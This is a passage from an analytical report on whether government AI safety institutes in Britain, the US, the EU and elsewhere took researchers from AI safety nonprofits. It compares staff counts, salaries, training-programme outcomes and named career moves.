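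Part-time and borrowed staff also complicate the count. The AI Security Institute's recruitment page mentions secondments, consulting contracts and other working patterns. A professor who spends two days a week at the institute could appear in its headcount as one person, although the university has lost only part of their time. Siddarth and Huang's nonprofit went without its founders for months, so they belong in the count, but treating them as ordinary hires would overstate its loss.

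### Years of experience as a measure of success

In his early reports, Hogarth measured hiring by the research team's total years of "frontier AI" experience. In June 2023 the total was three years, all from Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only AI researcher at the time. Eleven weeks later it was over 50. By 30 October it was 150, which the Frontier AI Taskforce described as a tripling of the research team's capacity. In February 2024, Hogarth called the total "our core KPI" (key performance indicator) and said it had grown from 150 in November to 168 in January.

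This was a reasonable way to judge whether the government was gaining people who understood the technology, but it cannot show whether AI safety was gaining people. Suppose AISI hires a safety researcher with eight years at DeepMind, an engineer who has spent eight years on DeepMind's products, and a physicist who has never worked on AI. The measure counts the researcher and the engineer equally, at eight years each, and the physicist not at all. But if DeepMind never replaces the researcher, the field gains only the engineer and the physicist, assuming they would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety.

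Counting total years of experience also gives more weight to long careers. An institute could raise its total faster by hiring one professor than several recent graduates, even if the graduates would enlarge the field more. The total can also rise without hiring, because everyone on the team gains a year of experience every year. If the institute updated its figures for existing staff, 23 researchers would together have added almost four years between November and January, about a fifth of the reported increase.

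It is unclear how the institute counted years of experience. In February 2024, Hogarth said Irving had eight years in machine learning. In *Why I joined AISI*, written later that year, Irving put it at ten years in AI and machine learning. The two-year difference may only reflect when each of them started counting, but it is more than a tenth of the increase from 150 to 168.

The first recruits were 23 researchers with a combined 168 years of experience, or about seven years each. A few professors with long careers could have pulled up the average, but the team as a whole was not made up of newcomers to AI. The total does not show how many of those years they had spent on safety.

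By May 2024 the institute had replaced the figure in its progress report with the number of technical researchers. Unlike the earlier figure, that number includes the physicist.

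## Where American, European and other governments found their staff

Of the seven people who first led the American institute, four came from other federal jobs, two from universities and one, Paul Christiano, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded. He is the only senior researcher known to have left a nonprofit for the institute, and ARC had already passed its evaluation work to METR when he left.

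### The first American leaders

The first two appointments, in February 2024, went to people already in government. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, was a special assistant to the president for economic policy, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was NIST's chief AI adviser, according to NIST (2024).

Five more leaders joined in April, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives their backgrounds. Mara Quintero Campbell had helped run another agency in the department, and Mark Latonero had been deputy director of the White House office that coordinated AI policy. Adam Russell directed the AI division of a research institute at the University of Southern California. Rob Reich, a political scientist, took leave from Stanford.

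Latonero had once advised the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, but he joined the institute from the White House, so he doesn't count as a hire from a nonprofit.

Of the five, only Christiano was to design and run tests. The others worked on strategy, operations, international relations and contact with civil society groups. Few people at an evaluation nonprofit would have been obvious candidates for those jobs, so the leaders' backgrounds are a poor guide to where the institute found its testers.

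### What Christiano had already handed over

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He worked there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. ARC, which he founded, looks for theoretical ways to align future AI systems with human interests.

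He also started ARC's evaluation project, which had become METR four months before the department named him head of AI safety. His appointment therefore took nobody off METR's staff. ARC, which no longer tested models, did lose its founder. Its research is theoretical, so not every good evaluator could have replaced him.

In government he went back to testing, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article by Transformer, still lists him as head of AI safety and describes the centre's technical staff as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington.

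While at CAISI, he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation calls him a senior technical adviser at the centre and says he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. So he can no longer do the main job the institute hired him for, although he can still advise on other research.

### The cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the institute risked losing nearly all its staff. On the first day of President Trump's second term, the federal Office of Personnel Management suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who have fewer protections than other civil servants. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an article published at the time in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that virtually all the institute's staff were on probation.

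Their being on probation doesn't show that they had all come from outside government, because probation also covers civil servants who have moved between agencies and some who have been promoted. The article describes the staff as mostly people who worried about catastrophic risks, not people whose main concern was bias or misinformation. This is one outside observer's impression, and someone can worry about catastrophe while working on something else. Still, it suggests that many recruits either worked on AI safety already or might have gone into it anyway.

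That February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that up to 500 of the agency's roughly 3,400 staff were at risk, and judged the institute "effectively done for".

The actual cut was much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, according to Axios (2025), and 42 of them worked in the offices that handle subsidies for chipmakers. None of the 73 were technical staff. The institute therefore lost at most 31 people in that round, and probably far fewer, because the cut also covered the rest of NIST.

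The dismissals did not send large numbers of government evaluators back to nonprofits. Some researchers may have left by choice while their jobs were in doubt, but a count of dismissals would not include them. Kelly had already left that February and later joined Anthropic, a frontier lab.

Renaming the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025 did not in itself move any staff. NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would stay inside the agency and work with its existing AI programmes.

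### Three directors in 2026

The government's next choice of director was Collin Burns, a former researcher at the frontier labs Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department picked him in April 2026 and then replaced him with Chris Fall. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through the paperwork for new staff when he was replaced, while Transformer says the White House removed him four days into the job.

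The White House seems to have removed Burns because he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that it did so after realising where he had worked, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to the company. If officials applied the same test to junior staff, CAISI would lose access to one of the largest groups of experienced safety researchers, and might try to recruit more from nonprofits and universities. But Burns is a single case, and a director attracts more political attention than an engineer.

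Fall resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. Arvind Raman, who also heads NIST, has been acting director since then. He was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he joined NIST in July, according to NIST (2026).

In October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The move would weaken the centre without returning anyone to a nonprofit. ABC News also mentions departures from the centre, but it is unclear how many people left or where they went.

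### How many people CAISI can employ

CAISI's budget gives a rough idea of its size. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated what the centre would need to do everything the administration had asked of it. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale in Washington, and a total cost of about $350,000 per employee with benefits and support. It then added 10% for other overheads, and 18% of the new total for contracts and computing.

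The same assumptions can turn a budget into a number of staff:

staff = budget / ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18)

In the 2026 financial year CAISI had about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That would pay for about 33 people.

| Annual funding | What the figure represents | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress, without the loan | 22 |
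| $15 million | Total for 2026, with the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the centre's tasks | 185 |

These figures estimate how many staff the money could pay for and are not headcounts. IFP used one salary for everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The centre may also pay nothing for staff on loan from other agencies.

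As a rough check, Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If that counts all of AISI's roughly 250 people, CAISI has fewer than about 83. If it counts only the 100 or so technical staff, CAISI has fewer than about 33, which fits the budget better. CAISI could also have only 33 people under the first reading, but AISI would then be more than seven times as large, and "more than three times" would be an odd description.

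CAISI probably did not take many people from nonprofits. Even if all 33 employees had come from them, that group would be about a third the size of AISI's technical staff. The figure excludes people who joined and then left, but a centre this small and young is unlikely to have had hundreds of them.

A larger budget would change this, because going from 33 staff to 185 would mean hiring about 150 more people, many of them evaluators, from a pool that AISI, the frontier labs and the nonprofits already share. IFP kept its staffing estimates low partly because outside organisations can do much of the research, so some of the extra money could pay nonprofits to do research without hiring away their staff.

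The centre has already been recruiting for some of this growth. In December 2025 it invited AI experts to register their interest, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and other routes. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* also mentions collaborations with nonprofits and says CAISI was expanding to carry out 17 tasks from the administration's AI plan. A nonprofit loses a researcher who takes a federal job, but may keep one who visits as a guest or works on a joint project.

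Pay and the hiring process limit how many people take the federal jobs. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal pay tops out at about $250,000 and calls federal hiring slow and bureaucratic. IFP notes that CAISI can pay senior scientists more than the standard scale.

It has also become harder to trace CAISI's junior staff through its publications, as one can with AISI's. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

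### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024 and planned for more than 140 staff. That total includes lawyers, economists, policy officials and assistants as well as technology specialists, because the office enforces a law as well as testing models. Comparing it with AISI's 100 or so technical staff would therefore exaggerate how many evaluators the office needs. It is unclear how many technical posts the office has filled.

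The office hires many of its specialists as contract agents, who are temporary EU employees. EU staff rules fix their pay by grade and experience, so a manager cannot simply match an offer from a frontier lab.

The rules also require contract agents to be EU citizens, with limited exceptions. A researcher at a nonprofit in Berkeley or London who has only an American or British passport would usually be ineligible, but a French or German colleague could apply. The rule therefore reduces the number of people the office can hire from American and British nonprofits. There is no confirmed figure for how many it has hired.

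### Institutes inside existing bodies

Some governments gave the work to existing organisations. Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute. Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on cybersecurity. Canada's institute, launched in 2024, runs much of its research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a long-established research organisation.

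These arrangements give an institute less reason to recruit from nonprofits, though it can still hire outsiders. When a government gives a university centre a new task, the centre's researchers can start testing AI systems without changing employer. If they previously worked on something else, such as data privacy, the AI safety field gains people who would not appear on a list of new hires. But an existing body's staff may already have worked on AI safety before it was renamed, and in that case the change does not add anyone to the field.

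Australia's case is closer to Britain's. It announced its institute in November 2025, within the federal industry department, and has had to recruit specialists for it, some of whom could come from nonprofits abroad.

The table compares the governments. "Unknown" does not mean zero, and the entries for Britain and the United States cover only people whose previous employers are publicly known.

| Country | Technical staff | Main sources of recruits | Documented hires from nonprofits |
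|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over 100 in 2026 | AI companies and universities, among named recruits | Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, on secondment |
| United States | Unknown; the 2026 budget would pay for about 33 staff of all kinds | Federal agencies and universities, among the first seven leaders; unknown for technical staff | Paul Christiano, from ARC |
| European Union | Unknown | Unknown; normally EU citizens | Unknown |
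| Japan | Unknown | Unknown; built inside an existing public agency | Unknown |
| Singapore | Unknown | An existing university research centre | Unknown |
| Canada | Unknown | Unknown; much of the research runs through existing bodies | Unknown |
| Australia | Unknown | Unknown; recruiting afresh | Unknown |

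## What the recruits would have done without a government post

Few people who chose a government institute have said publicly what else they considered. Those who did named AI or technology companies, and none of them seems to have mentioned a job at a nonprofit. They were also already committed to AI safety. This suggests that many recruits would have worked on safety anyway (a high p in the formula) but few of them at a nonprofit (a low q), though the evidence comes from only three people.

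### What a government can offer

One argument in the institutes' favour is that they can recruit people no nonprofit could have hired. Governments can act on what researchers find, and AISI also offers access to unreleased models and a job in London. It can also recruit from the civil service and the intelligence agencies. Some recruits may prefer an employer their family has heard of to a small charity that depends on donations.

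Public authority is the best-documented attraction of a government post. Irving wrote that he joined AISI to do technical work that would inform governments and help society coordinate to reduce risk. He thought this work lacked senior researchers even more than the rest of AI safety did. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 when he was about to leave, he recalled that within days of arriving he was helping to word safety commitments for an international summit in Seoul. A nonprofit can comment on a text like that but is less likely to change the draft.

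Access to models is a weaker argument. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advert from June 2026, promises early access to several frontier models and to records of their reasoning from more than one lab. But Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), an advert from its last months as a nonprofit, also offered the chance to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release, and METR has done such tests since 2023. Someone who mainly wanted to see unreleased models could have gone to either group.

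AISI's London office matters to people who can't or don't want to leave Britain. METR has advertised its research jobs in Berkeley, at one time with the option of working remotely. Apollo is in London and can sponsor visas, so for a British evaluator it was a more obvious alternative to AISI than METR was.

Government most plausibly found new people in the security services. The New York Times reports that Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, used to be a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He would have been unlikely to join an evaluation nonprofit instead. But he already worked on AI for the government, and some of that work may have been close to AISI's. It is also unclear how many of AISI's technical staff have a similar background.

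The evidence that recruits value a recognised employer is indirect. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, an article about AISI's first job adverts, quotes Ellie O'Shea, a consultant at the recruitment firm Trident Search. She said that public sector projects offer more security than private ones, and that the clearance people get for them makes them more valuable to later employers. She added that more and more candidates wanted to use their skills to help others. But she was describing government technology jobs in general, before AISI had hired many people.

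All of this might explain why someone would choose AISI over a nonprofit, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have left the field. Irving wanted to work in government, which no nonprofit could have offered him, but he was already doing safety research at DeepMind.

### The alternatives that recruits named

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined AISI in April 2024. He explained the decision by comparing AISI with the safety teams at AI companies, and did not mention nonprofits. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought AISI was the better choice. He had also felt uneasy at the labs because safety work there can speed up AI progress as well as make it safer.

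He may not have considered a nonprofit. By his later account, he believed in 2023 that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged in an AI company, which had the scale and the deepest access to models. He saw his move as giving up that research to advise on policy. He now calls his belief about companies "a bad take" and thinks independent groups can try approaches that the companies neglect.

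So AISI probably didn't take Irving from a nonprofit, because in 2023 he would have expected to do less at a nonprofit than at DeepMind. He might have chosen differently with the views he held by 2026, when he left to start a nonprofit. If other lab researchers have changed their minds in the same way, more of AISI's later recruits may have had a nonprofit as their second choice.

Xander Davies turned down a technology job in San Francisco. The New York Times doesn't specify the job, which could have been safety research at a frontier lab or ordinary software work. OATML's *Xander Davies*, a profile by Yarin Gal's group at Oxford, says he had founded the Harvard AI Safety Team as a student. He was on AISI's founding team and started a doctorate with Gal's group in 2024. Given that history, he would probably have ended up in AI safety anyway, possibly at a nonprofit, but he hasn't named one.

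Jay Bailey, who had worked on evaluations at AISI, wrote in *Jay Bailey's Shortform* that he was deciding between Google DeepMind's safety team and Australia's new institute. He promised that if he joined a frontier lab, he would give away everything he earned above what a less lucrative job would have paid. In replies to readers, he said he would very likely choose Australia and was waiting for security clearance. He worried that his work at a lab might advance AI's abilities more than its safety, or mostly protect the company's reputation, and that working there might persuade him that alignment was easier than it is.

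Both of Bailey's options were safety jobs, and neither was at a nonprofit. Choosing the Australian job would not take staff from the nonprofits, though it might cost them money if he would have donated the other job's extra pay to safety groups.

Other recruits have known backgrounds but have not said what they would have done otherwise. Joseph Bloom, who leads AISI's work on model transparency, had maintained widely used software for studying the inside of neural networks and trained on a safety research fellowship. He would probably have stayed in AI safety, but it is unclear whether he would have worked at a nonprofit, at a lab or on his own.

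### Why nonprofits may be missing from these accounts

Published accounts mostly come from people who took the job. A researcher who considered AISI and stayed at METR has little reason to write about it. Bailey, unusually, wrote before the decision was final.

The accounts are also often part of a recruitment effort. AISI published Irving's first essay on its website, and it ends with an invitation to apply. He published the later one on his personal site, but in it he also asks experienced researchers to take his old job. An author trying to persuade people at OpenAI or DeepMind will naturally compare AISI with a lab.

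Journalists have a similar preference, because a recruit who gave up a very highly paid job in San Francisco makes a better story than one who turned down a nonprofit. AI safety is also a small field, and recruits may not want to name a nonprofit they rejected if they expect to work with it later. AISI told applicants in a June 2026 advert that they may collaborate with METR and FAR.AI.

Three accounts would be too few even without these problems. If half of all recruits would otherwise have been at a nonprofit, a random sample of three would still have a one in eight chance of including no one from that half.

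No institute seems to have published a survey of its recruits' second choices. AISI could easily produce one by asking new staff which other offers they had when they accepted and reporting the answers by type of employer.

### What the pay gaps imply

AISI's first adverts, in January 2024, offered £85,000 to £135,000, according to The Stack, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. The government reached these salaries by adding an allowance to the usual salary. For example, the person leading AISI's analysis of safeguards would get a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290.

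AISI still pays this way, and its top rate has barely changed. In June 2026 most offers were between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI expected to fill the advertised research job at its second-lowest technical grade, which paid £85,000 to £95,000, or one grade higher for exceptional candidates.

The best comparisons are adverts for similar work posted at about the same time. Apollo Research's figures come from its October 2025 advert and its *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* (2026). The other figures come from METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026) and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026). METR's pay is converted at $1.35 to the pound, the rate in Apollo's advert.

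| Employer and job | Date | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, researcher or engineer at the expected grade | June 2026 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| AISI, top technical grade | June 2026 | £145,000 |
| Apollo, evaluations researcher or engineer, London | October 2025 | £100,000–£200,000 |
| Apollo, software engineer, London | 2026 | £100,000–£200,000, plus equity |
| METR, research staff | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 (about £185,000–£333,000) |
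| Anthropic, alignment researcher or engineer, London | Mid-2026 | £260,000–£370,000 |

METR wanted people who could manage other researchers, so AISI's top grade is the fairer comparison for the METR job. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. At the expected grade, that is worth about £12,800 a year and brings the total package to between £98,000 and £108,000.

METR's lowest salary is higher than AISI's top rate, even with the pension included, so a researcher who moves from METR to AISI would normally take a pay cut. METR competes on pay with the labs rather than with AISI. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and its range overlaps with Anthropic's.

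METR's pay may once have been closer to AISI's. Two undated METR adverts, apparently from late 2023 or 2024, offered $158,000 to $276,000 (METR) and, for research engineers, $180,000 to $420,000 (METR). AISI's top advertised salary was then £135,000, or about $170,000, which falls within the lower range. METR's lowest advertised salary has since risen to $250,000, while AISI's highest has risen by only £10,000.

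Apollo is AISI's closest competitor on pay. AISI's package at the expected grade overlaps with the bottom of Apollo's range, and both employers are in London. A junior evaluator with offers from both might reasonably choose based on the work, while a senior one could earn £55,000 more at Apollo. Apollo can also offer equity now that it is a company.

The gap with the labs is much larger. Anthropic's lowest salary for the London job is £115,000 above AISI's top rate. An earlier version of the advert offered £250,000 to £270,000 plus equity. But Anthropic was hiring in London only "opportunistically" and gave priority to San Francisco, so many people who would have wanted the job could not have got it.

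Low pay probably also affects who accepts AISI's offers. An experienced evaluator who gives up £100,000 a year to work there must care a lot about the work, and so would probably have found another way to do it. The pay gap therefore makes it more likely that AISI's senior recruits were already in the field or on their way into it.

AISI can compete on salary for people early in their careers, such as those finishing a fellowship or living on a research grant, even though it can't for METR's staff. The fellowship Bloom attended pays $1,250 a week, equivalent to $65,000 a year, and AISI's expected salary is well above that.

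### Where graduates of training programmes go

The fellowship is MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* says 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and 75% of its alumni now work in the field. It lists AISI among their employers, along with METR, Apollo, Redwood, FAR.AI and the main labs, but doesn't give the number who went to each. AISI's advert describes training at MATS or a similar programme as a useful sign in a candidate, so the institute and the nonprofits hire from the same programme.

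The most useful figures are from early to mid-2024, when AISI was still small, and show roughly what graduates did before the government was hiring many of them. In a MATS survey of 72 alumni, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 1.4% worked on making AI more capable. Several others were in academia or considering government and policy work.

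Nearly four in five respondents were working on AI safety without much help from AISI. But only 46% of alumni answered the survey, and those who had left the field had less reason to respond. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents worked on safety, and 90% if all of them did. The survey also doesn't separate jobs at nonprofits from jobs at labs.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers a smaller group, fellows who continued their research after the main programme, but gives a better idea of the types of employer. In December 2024, a third of them were doing independent research, 22% were doing a PhD, and 17% had not found work. Only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and another 6% were building skills in ordinary industry jobs. The percentages would fit a group of about 18 people, in which case 6% is one person.

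Most of these fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. This is another reason to be careful with what recruits say they would otherwise have done. A fellow hired by AISI might sincerely have said they would have gone to a lab, when they would more likely have ended up on a research grant or in a PhD.

When AISI hires an independent researcher, no employer loses staff. The move is still a relocation, but a funder can give the next grant to someone else. Replacing a grant holder should be easier than replacing an experienced evaluator at METR, if funders have other good applicants.

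Later figures, from a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, add little and are hard to trust. In the summary, 50 to 80% or more of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, but in the table the share is 83 to 100% for every cohort. The table also lists the entire latest cohort as working at frontier labs. The survey also recorded government jobs, but the table has no column for them.

ARENA, a London course that teaches the engineering side of safety research, reports what its graduates plan to do but not where they end up. About 370 people applied for the 30 places on its January and February 2026 course. By the end, four of the 29 participants were partway through applying for a specific safety job, and nearly all the others were applying for safety jobs or planned to. Apollo's chief executive and a member of AISI's staff gave careers talks, which suggests that the two employers were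 interested in the same people.

Many of the participants were mid-career software engineers who wanted to move into AI safety. Their chances of finding a safety job without AISI depend on how much experience they have. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. He has written that for many of the applicants MATS turns away, the best option is a PhD in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company. People with more experience are in a much stronger position. Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) that hiring managers have the money and a clear need for staff but find it "extremely hard to hire" people who are good enough.

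Kidd's programme trains people for these employers, so he has some incentive to describe a shortage. But ARENA's long queue of applicants and METR's high salaries fit his account. If AISI had not hired its senior evaluators, several other safety employers would have wanted them, but a software engineer who had just finished ARENA might have had to go back to software work.

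## Whether nonprofits lost people or found it harder to hire

If government hiring had made it harder for nonprofits to keep or hire staff, their staff numbers should have stalled or fallen between June 2023 and May 2024, when AISI grew from one researcher to more than 30. Of the five groups with at least some published staff figures, only Redwood clearly shrank. Most of the researchers who left Redwood and whose later jobs are public went to Anthropic.

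### Staff numbers at five groups

None of the five groups seems to have published its headcount for every year. The figures below come from the groups' own updates, American tax returns, a press report and Stephen McAleese's two estimates of how many people work on AI safety. All the 2025 figures come from McAleese.

| Group | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Unknown | Unknown | 20–29, estimated from pay | 31 | 35 |
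| Apollo | Not yet founded | 7 | 15 | 19 | Unknown |
| Redwood | 38, including a co-working space | Unknown | Unknown | 10 | Unknown |
| FAR.AI | Unknown | Unknown | 22 | 15 | Unknown |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 10 | Unknown |

The two sources count staff differently. A nonprofit's tax return counts everyone it employed at any point in the year. McAleese estimated full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one, and tried to include only people working on safety. FAR.AI's apparent fall from 22 to 15 is therefore probably not a loss. The 22 comes from its 2024 tax return, reproduced by Siviq, a website about nonprofits' finances, and would include staff of the co-working space it ran in Berkeley. FAR.AI's spending also tripled in 2024, to $8.6 million.

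Apollo Research is the best test, because it was hiring evaluators in London at the same time as AISI. It grew from 7 to 15 FTEs in about eight months, up to spring 2024. Its *18-month update* (December 2024) announced plans to do more evaluations and pre-release testing in 2025. AISI doesn't seem to have crowded Apollo out, although Apollo was so small that eight more people roughly doubled its staff.

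METR's figures are less complete. *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's 2024 tax return by the American news organisation ProPublica, gives total pay of about $4.1 million but no headcount. At $140,000 to $200,000 a person, which is plausible given the salaries on the return, that would pay for 20 to 29 people. The headcount of 35 is from August 2026. METR seems to have grown throughout, but the numbers are too rough to rule out a pause of a few months.

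Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, another summary of tax data, lists five employees at the Center for AI Safety in 2022. McAleese counted five technical staff and five working on advocacy there in 2025. Two figures three years apart can't show whether the centre lost people in between.

### Why Redwood shrank

Redwood employed 38 people in 2022, according to Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, but some of them ran Constellation, a co-working space for AI safety groups. McAleese listed Constellation as a separate organisation with 18 FTEs in 2025. If Constellation was about that size in 2022, the rest of Redwood shrank from about 20 people to 10.

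ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* helps date the decline in Redwood's staff. Redwood's total pay fell from $5.1 million in 2022 to $3.3 million in 2023 and $0.7 million in 2024. The 2024 figure exaggerates the decline in staff. It roughly equals the pay of just three people on the tax return, one of whom left in July, so Redwood probably paid other researchers another way, such as through contracts.

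Among Redwood's better-paid technical staff, two left in June 2023, one in July, one in November and one in July 2024. The timing fits AISI's first hiring wave, and Hogarth wrote in September 2023 that his team included researchers with experience at Redwood. But three of the five later appeared at Anthropic.

Redwood also took in only $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. It ended the year with $6.5 million in net assets, so it was not about to run out of money, but with almost no new income it may have been reluctant to hire.

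### What counts of the whole field can show

McAleese first estimated in 2022 that about 400 FTEs worked on AI safety (300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as governance). His second estimate, in September 2025, was about 1,100 (600 technical and 500 non-technical). He listed organisations and judged how many people at each worked on safety from its website, staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. He described the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

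The 2025 total includes the state institutes, so their staff must be subtracted before it can be used to assess nonprofits. McAleese listed 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff at AISI, 50 staff at the EU AI Office and 10 at CAISI, for a total of 135. The organisations on his lists that were still active had 1,109 staff, which leaves 974 outside the institutes. On these figures, the field outside the institutes more than doubled in three years, and the institutes account for about a fifth of the total growth.

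The remaining 974 include about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and others at university groups and funders, so not all of them are at nonprofits.

Some of the growth also comes from wider counting, because the second list covered more organisations. Readers disputed many of the entries:

- A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing.
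- A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, thought only about a quarter of its 25 people belonged on the list.
- Another reader noticed that one organisation appeared twice.
- One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years had always gone up, and suggested that he was still missing a third to a half of technical researchers.

Ryan Kidd's estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers is two to four times McAleese's.

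McAleese also fitted a growth curve to the number of technical staff and found growth of 21% a year. This curve cannot show whether the institutes drew staff away from nonprofits, because he gave each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding. He therefore counted 31 people at METR in 2023, the same as in 2025. A nonprofit that lost half its staff in 2024 and refilled the jobs by 2025 would show no change in his data.

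### What people in the field have said

Few nonprofit leaders or funders seem to have said publicly that they lost staff or candidates to a government. EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, an entry in an online reference work, makes the clearest claim that this happened. It describes a "brain drain" from safety organisations into the American institute and says key hires came from groups including METR and Apollo, but it gives no names or source, so it is weak evidence. Paul Christiano's move from ARC, METR's former parent, might explain the mention of METR, but not of Apollo.

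Beth Barnes, who founded METR, discussed the competition for staff in more detail when replying to comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a LessWrong post about Anthropic's safety policy. Critics there complained that evaluation groups had themselves absorbed too many people. One guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding outside the labs had gone into plans built around evaluations and the commitments companies would base on them, and said METR, Apollo and evaluation work in general had become the most popular and prestigious choice in AI safety. If that is right, the nonprofits were attracting plenty of candidates while AISI was growing.

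Barnes answered that only two or three of METR's current employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before they joined. She said she keeps track of this because "I don't want to pull people away from doing other good work". Another commenter disagreed and said that about half of METR's staff had been around AI safety for years. The commenter named 14 of them and thought these people would probably be working on a related project if METR did not exist. Barnes replied that most of the 14 had been students or grantmakers, or had done only part-time or non-technical work.

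Barnes counted only relocations, while her critic also counted people like Ben, who had no safety job yet but was on his way to one. This difference changes the estimate of how well the field recovers when METR loses someone. METR would nearly always fill the vacancy with a newcomer by Barnes's measure, but only about half the time by her critic's. In the other half of cases, the recruit would leave a gap elsewhere in the field, unless another newcomer filled it.

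In discussing who had taken the most researchers, the participants mainly talked about the labs. One thought Anthropic had done enormous damage to the supply of safety researchers elsewhere, and Google DeepMind's safety team a moderate amount. Another ranked METR and Apollo next after the labs as places people had gone to work, and someone replied that AISI was much larger than either. The reply was only about size, but if METR and Apollo were big enough to affect the supply of researchers, AISI was too.

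AISI could have drawn people away from nonprofits without much written evidence of it. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, about twice Apollo's staff. That month it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to "hire more top talent", which put it in the same local job market as METR, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety. Someone who chose AISI over one of these groups would not show up as a departure, and the group might not know why it had lost the candidate. Nonprofit leaders who work with AISI also have a reason not to complain about it in public.

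This argument shows that crowding out could have happened, but not how much. The amount depends on how many of AISI's recruits would otherwise have taken a nonprofit job, and the few who have described their alternatives named companies or another government institute. METR could also offer higher salaries than AISI to most of the people they both wanted.

### Where the nonprofits' researchers went

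Barnes compared METR with Anthropic to show how few people METR had taken from the field. She named 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on safety before they joined, 21 of them at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine full time at universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of the 30, and thought there were probably another 30 she was less sure about.

Four of the 30 had worked at Redwood. The tax returns show when three of them left. The fourth, Tao Lin, worked at Redwood in 2022 and at METR in 2024, according to Siviq's *Tao Lin*. The table lists these four alongside the named people who went from nonprofits to government institutes.

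| Person | Nonprofit | Later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ziegler | Redwood, until June 2023 | Anthropic |
| Kshitij Sachan | Redwood, until November 2023 | Anthropic |
| Fabien Roger | Redwood, until July 2024 | Anthropic |
| Tao Lin | Redwood in 2022, METR in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | ARC, until April 2024 | US AI Safety Institute |
| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project | AISI, on secondment from 2023 |

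At the five groups with staff figures, four people are known to have gone to a lab and none to a government. The real gap is probably narrower, because Barnes was naming researchers she knew, and researchers at Anthropic are often well known. The previous employers of most of AISI's technical staff are not public. Some of the four may also have had other jobs before joining Anthropic.

Hiring by the labs is still a better explanation than hiring by AISI for most of the documented staff losses. The labs pay far more than AISI, and they were hiring safety researchers before AISI existed.

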